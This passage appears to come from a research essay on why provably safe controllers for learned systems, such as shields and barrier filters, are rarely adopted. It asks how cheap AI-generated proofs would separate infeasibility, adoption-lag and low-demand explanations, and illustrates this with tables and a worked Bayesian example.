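Proof effort, P, was the largest item for seL4, and the specifications took only a small part of the effort. For a shield, P is already close to zero because software computes the shield from the model. This has been roughly true since the first shielding tools appeared, yet companies have not visibly adopted them, which suggests that the other terms matter more, at least for shields. AI could reduce P more for barrier functions, by searching for invariant sets and checking the filter's code.

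| Cost | Effect of automated proof |
|---|---|
| Writing and repairing proofs | Falls sharply |
| Expertise in proof tools | Falls, though someone must understand the result |
| Writing the model in a formal language | Probably falls |
| Establishing that the model holds | Little change |
| Deciding what counts as safe | Little change |
| Persuading assessors | Uncertain |
| Speed or freedom lost to a cautious controller | Falls only if AI finds better backups |

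Establishing a model can require interviewing many people, and a theorem prover would not shorten those interviews. One of ARIA's teams, led by the start-up HASH, works on medicine supply chains. Ammann's programme reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

Whether a proof is accepted depends on institutions. Ammann points out that a proof is useful only to the extent that others will act on it, and that they need good reason to believe it describes the actual system. An assessor of a robot would want to know that the machine on the factory floor has the brakes, software version and payload that the model assumes. Airbus had to argue at length before the authorities gave certification credit for proofs about code, even though such proofs raise fewer questions of this kind. If proofs became easy to produce, assessors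 might get more practice at judging them, or they might receive too many to check the assumptions behind each one.

### What each reading predicts

If proofs took little effort to produce, that would create a useful natural experiment, because most other factors affecting adoption would stay the same. Ordinary verified software serves as a control group. If its use grows while shields and barrier filters are still used only in research, neither the effort of proof nor a general distrust of formal methods can explain the difference.

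| Outcome once proof is cheap | Infeasibility reading | Adoption-lag reading | Low-demand reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software and proven learned controllers both spread | Unexpected, except on machines that are easy to model | Expected, after some years | Expected where proof now costs less than the tests it replaces |
| Only verified software spreads | Expected | Plausible at first, then less so each year | Expected where testing still seems good enough |
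| Neither spreads | Possible, but explains only the controllers | Plausible if engineers don't yet trust or know the tools | Expected |

Demand for proofs depends on their price, so a company that turns down a £500,000 proof may accept one that costs £5,000. If companies quickly adopted proofs after the price fell, that would show they had earlier turned them down because of cost. A lower price would not, however, supply a missing limit on what pedestrians will do.

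This makes a fall in the price of proof more informative than the passage of time, which could not separate infeasibility from low demand. Suppose the three readings are equally likely at first. Suppose also that the chance that some company relies on a proven learned controller within five years of proof becoming cheap is 70% under adoption lag, 30% under low demand and 5% under infeasibility. If a company does, the probabilities become 67% for adoption lag, 29% for low demand and 5% for infeasibility. If none does, they become 15%, 36% and 49%. The inputs are guesses, but any set in which some reluctant buyers might buy once proof is cheap will make infeasibility more likely than low demand if nobody buys.

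We would learn more from which types of machine use proofs than from how many machines use them. The makers of a robot arm in a cage can obtain a valid model. If they still don't use proofs that take almost no effort, they probably don't think the guarantee is worth the remaining trouble. If proofs become common on such arms but not on cars in city traffic, the lack of a valid model is the more likely reason they aren't used on cars.
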